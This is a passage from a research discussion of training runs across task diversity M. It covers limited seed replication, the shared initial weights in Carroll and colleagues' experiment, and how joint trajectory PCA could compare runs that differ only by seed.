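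Only the first row has more than one seed, so the evidence that chance matters little comes from the smallest network at $M = \infty$. The evidence about size and task diversity comes from single runs. These runs support each other, because neighbouring values of $M$ give similar results and the same pattern appears at several sizes. But all the networks in the main experiment of Carroll and colleagues started from the same initial weights, so a peculiarity of those weights could affect the results at every value of $M$.

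Additional seeds would be most useful at values of $M$ from about 128 to 512, on either side of the threshold. They would show whether runs with the same $M$ split between the two predictors, as in Nguyen and Reddy's classification experiments, or all stop at about the same point between them.

Carroll and colleagues point out that joint trajectory PCA can also compare training runs that differ only in their seed. At a fixed value of $M$, it would show whether the runs follow the same path through the space of predictions. Their critical times would show whether the paths turn at the same training step. Researchers could vary the initial weights, the batch order and the set of tasks one at a time to separate their effects.
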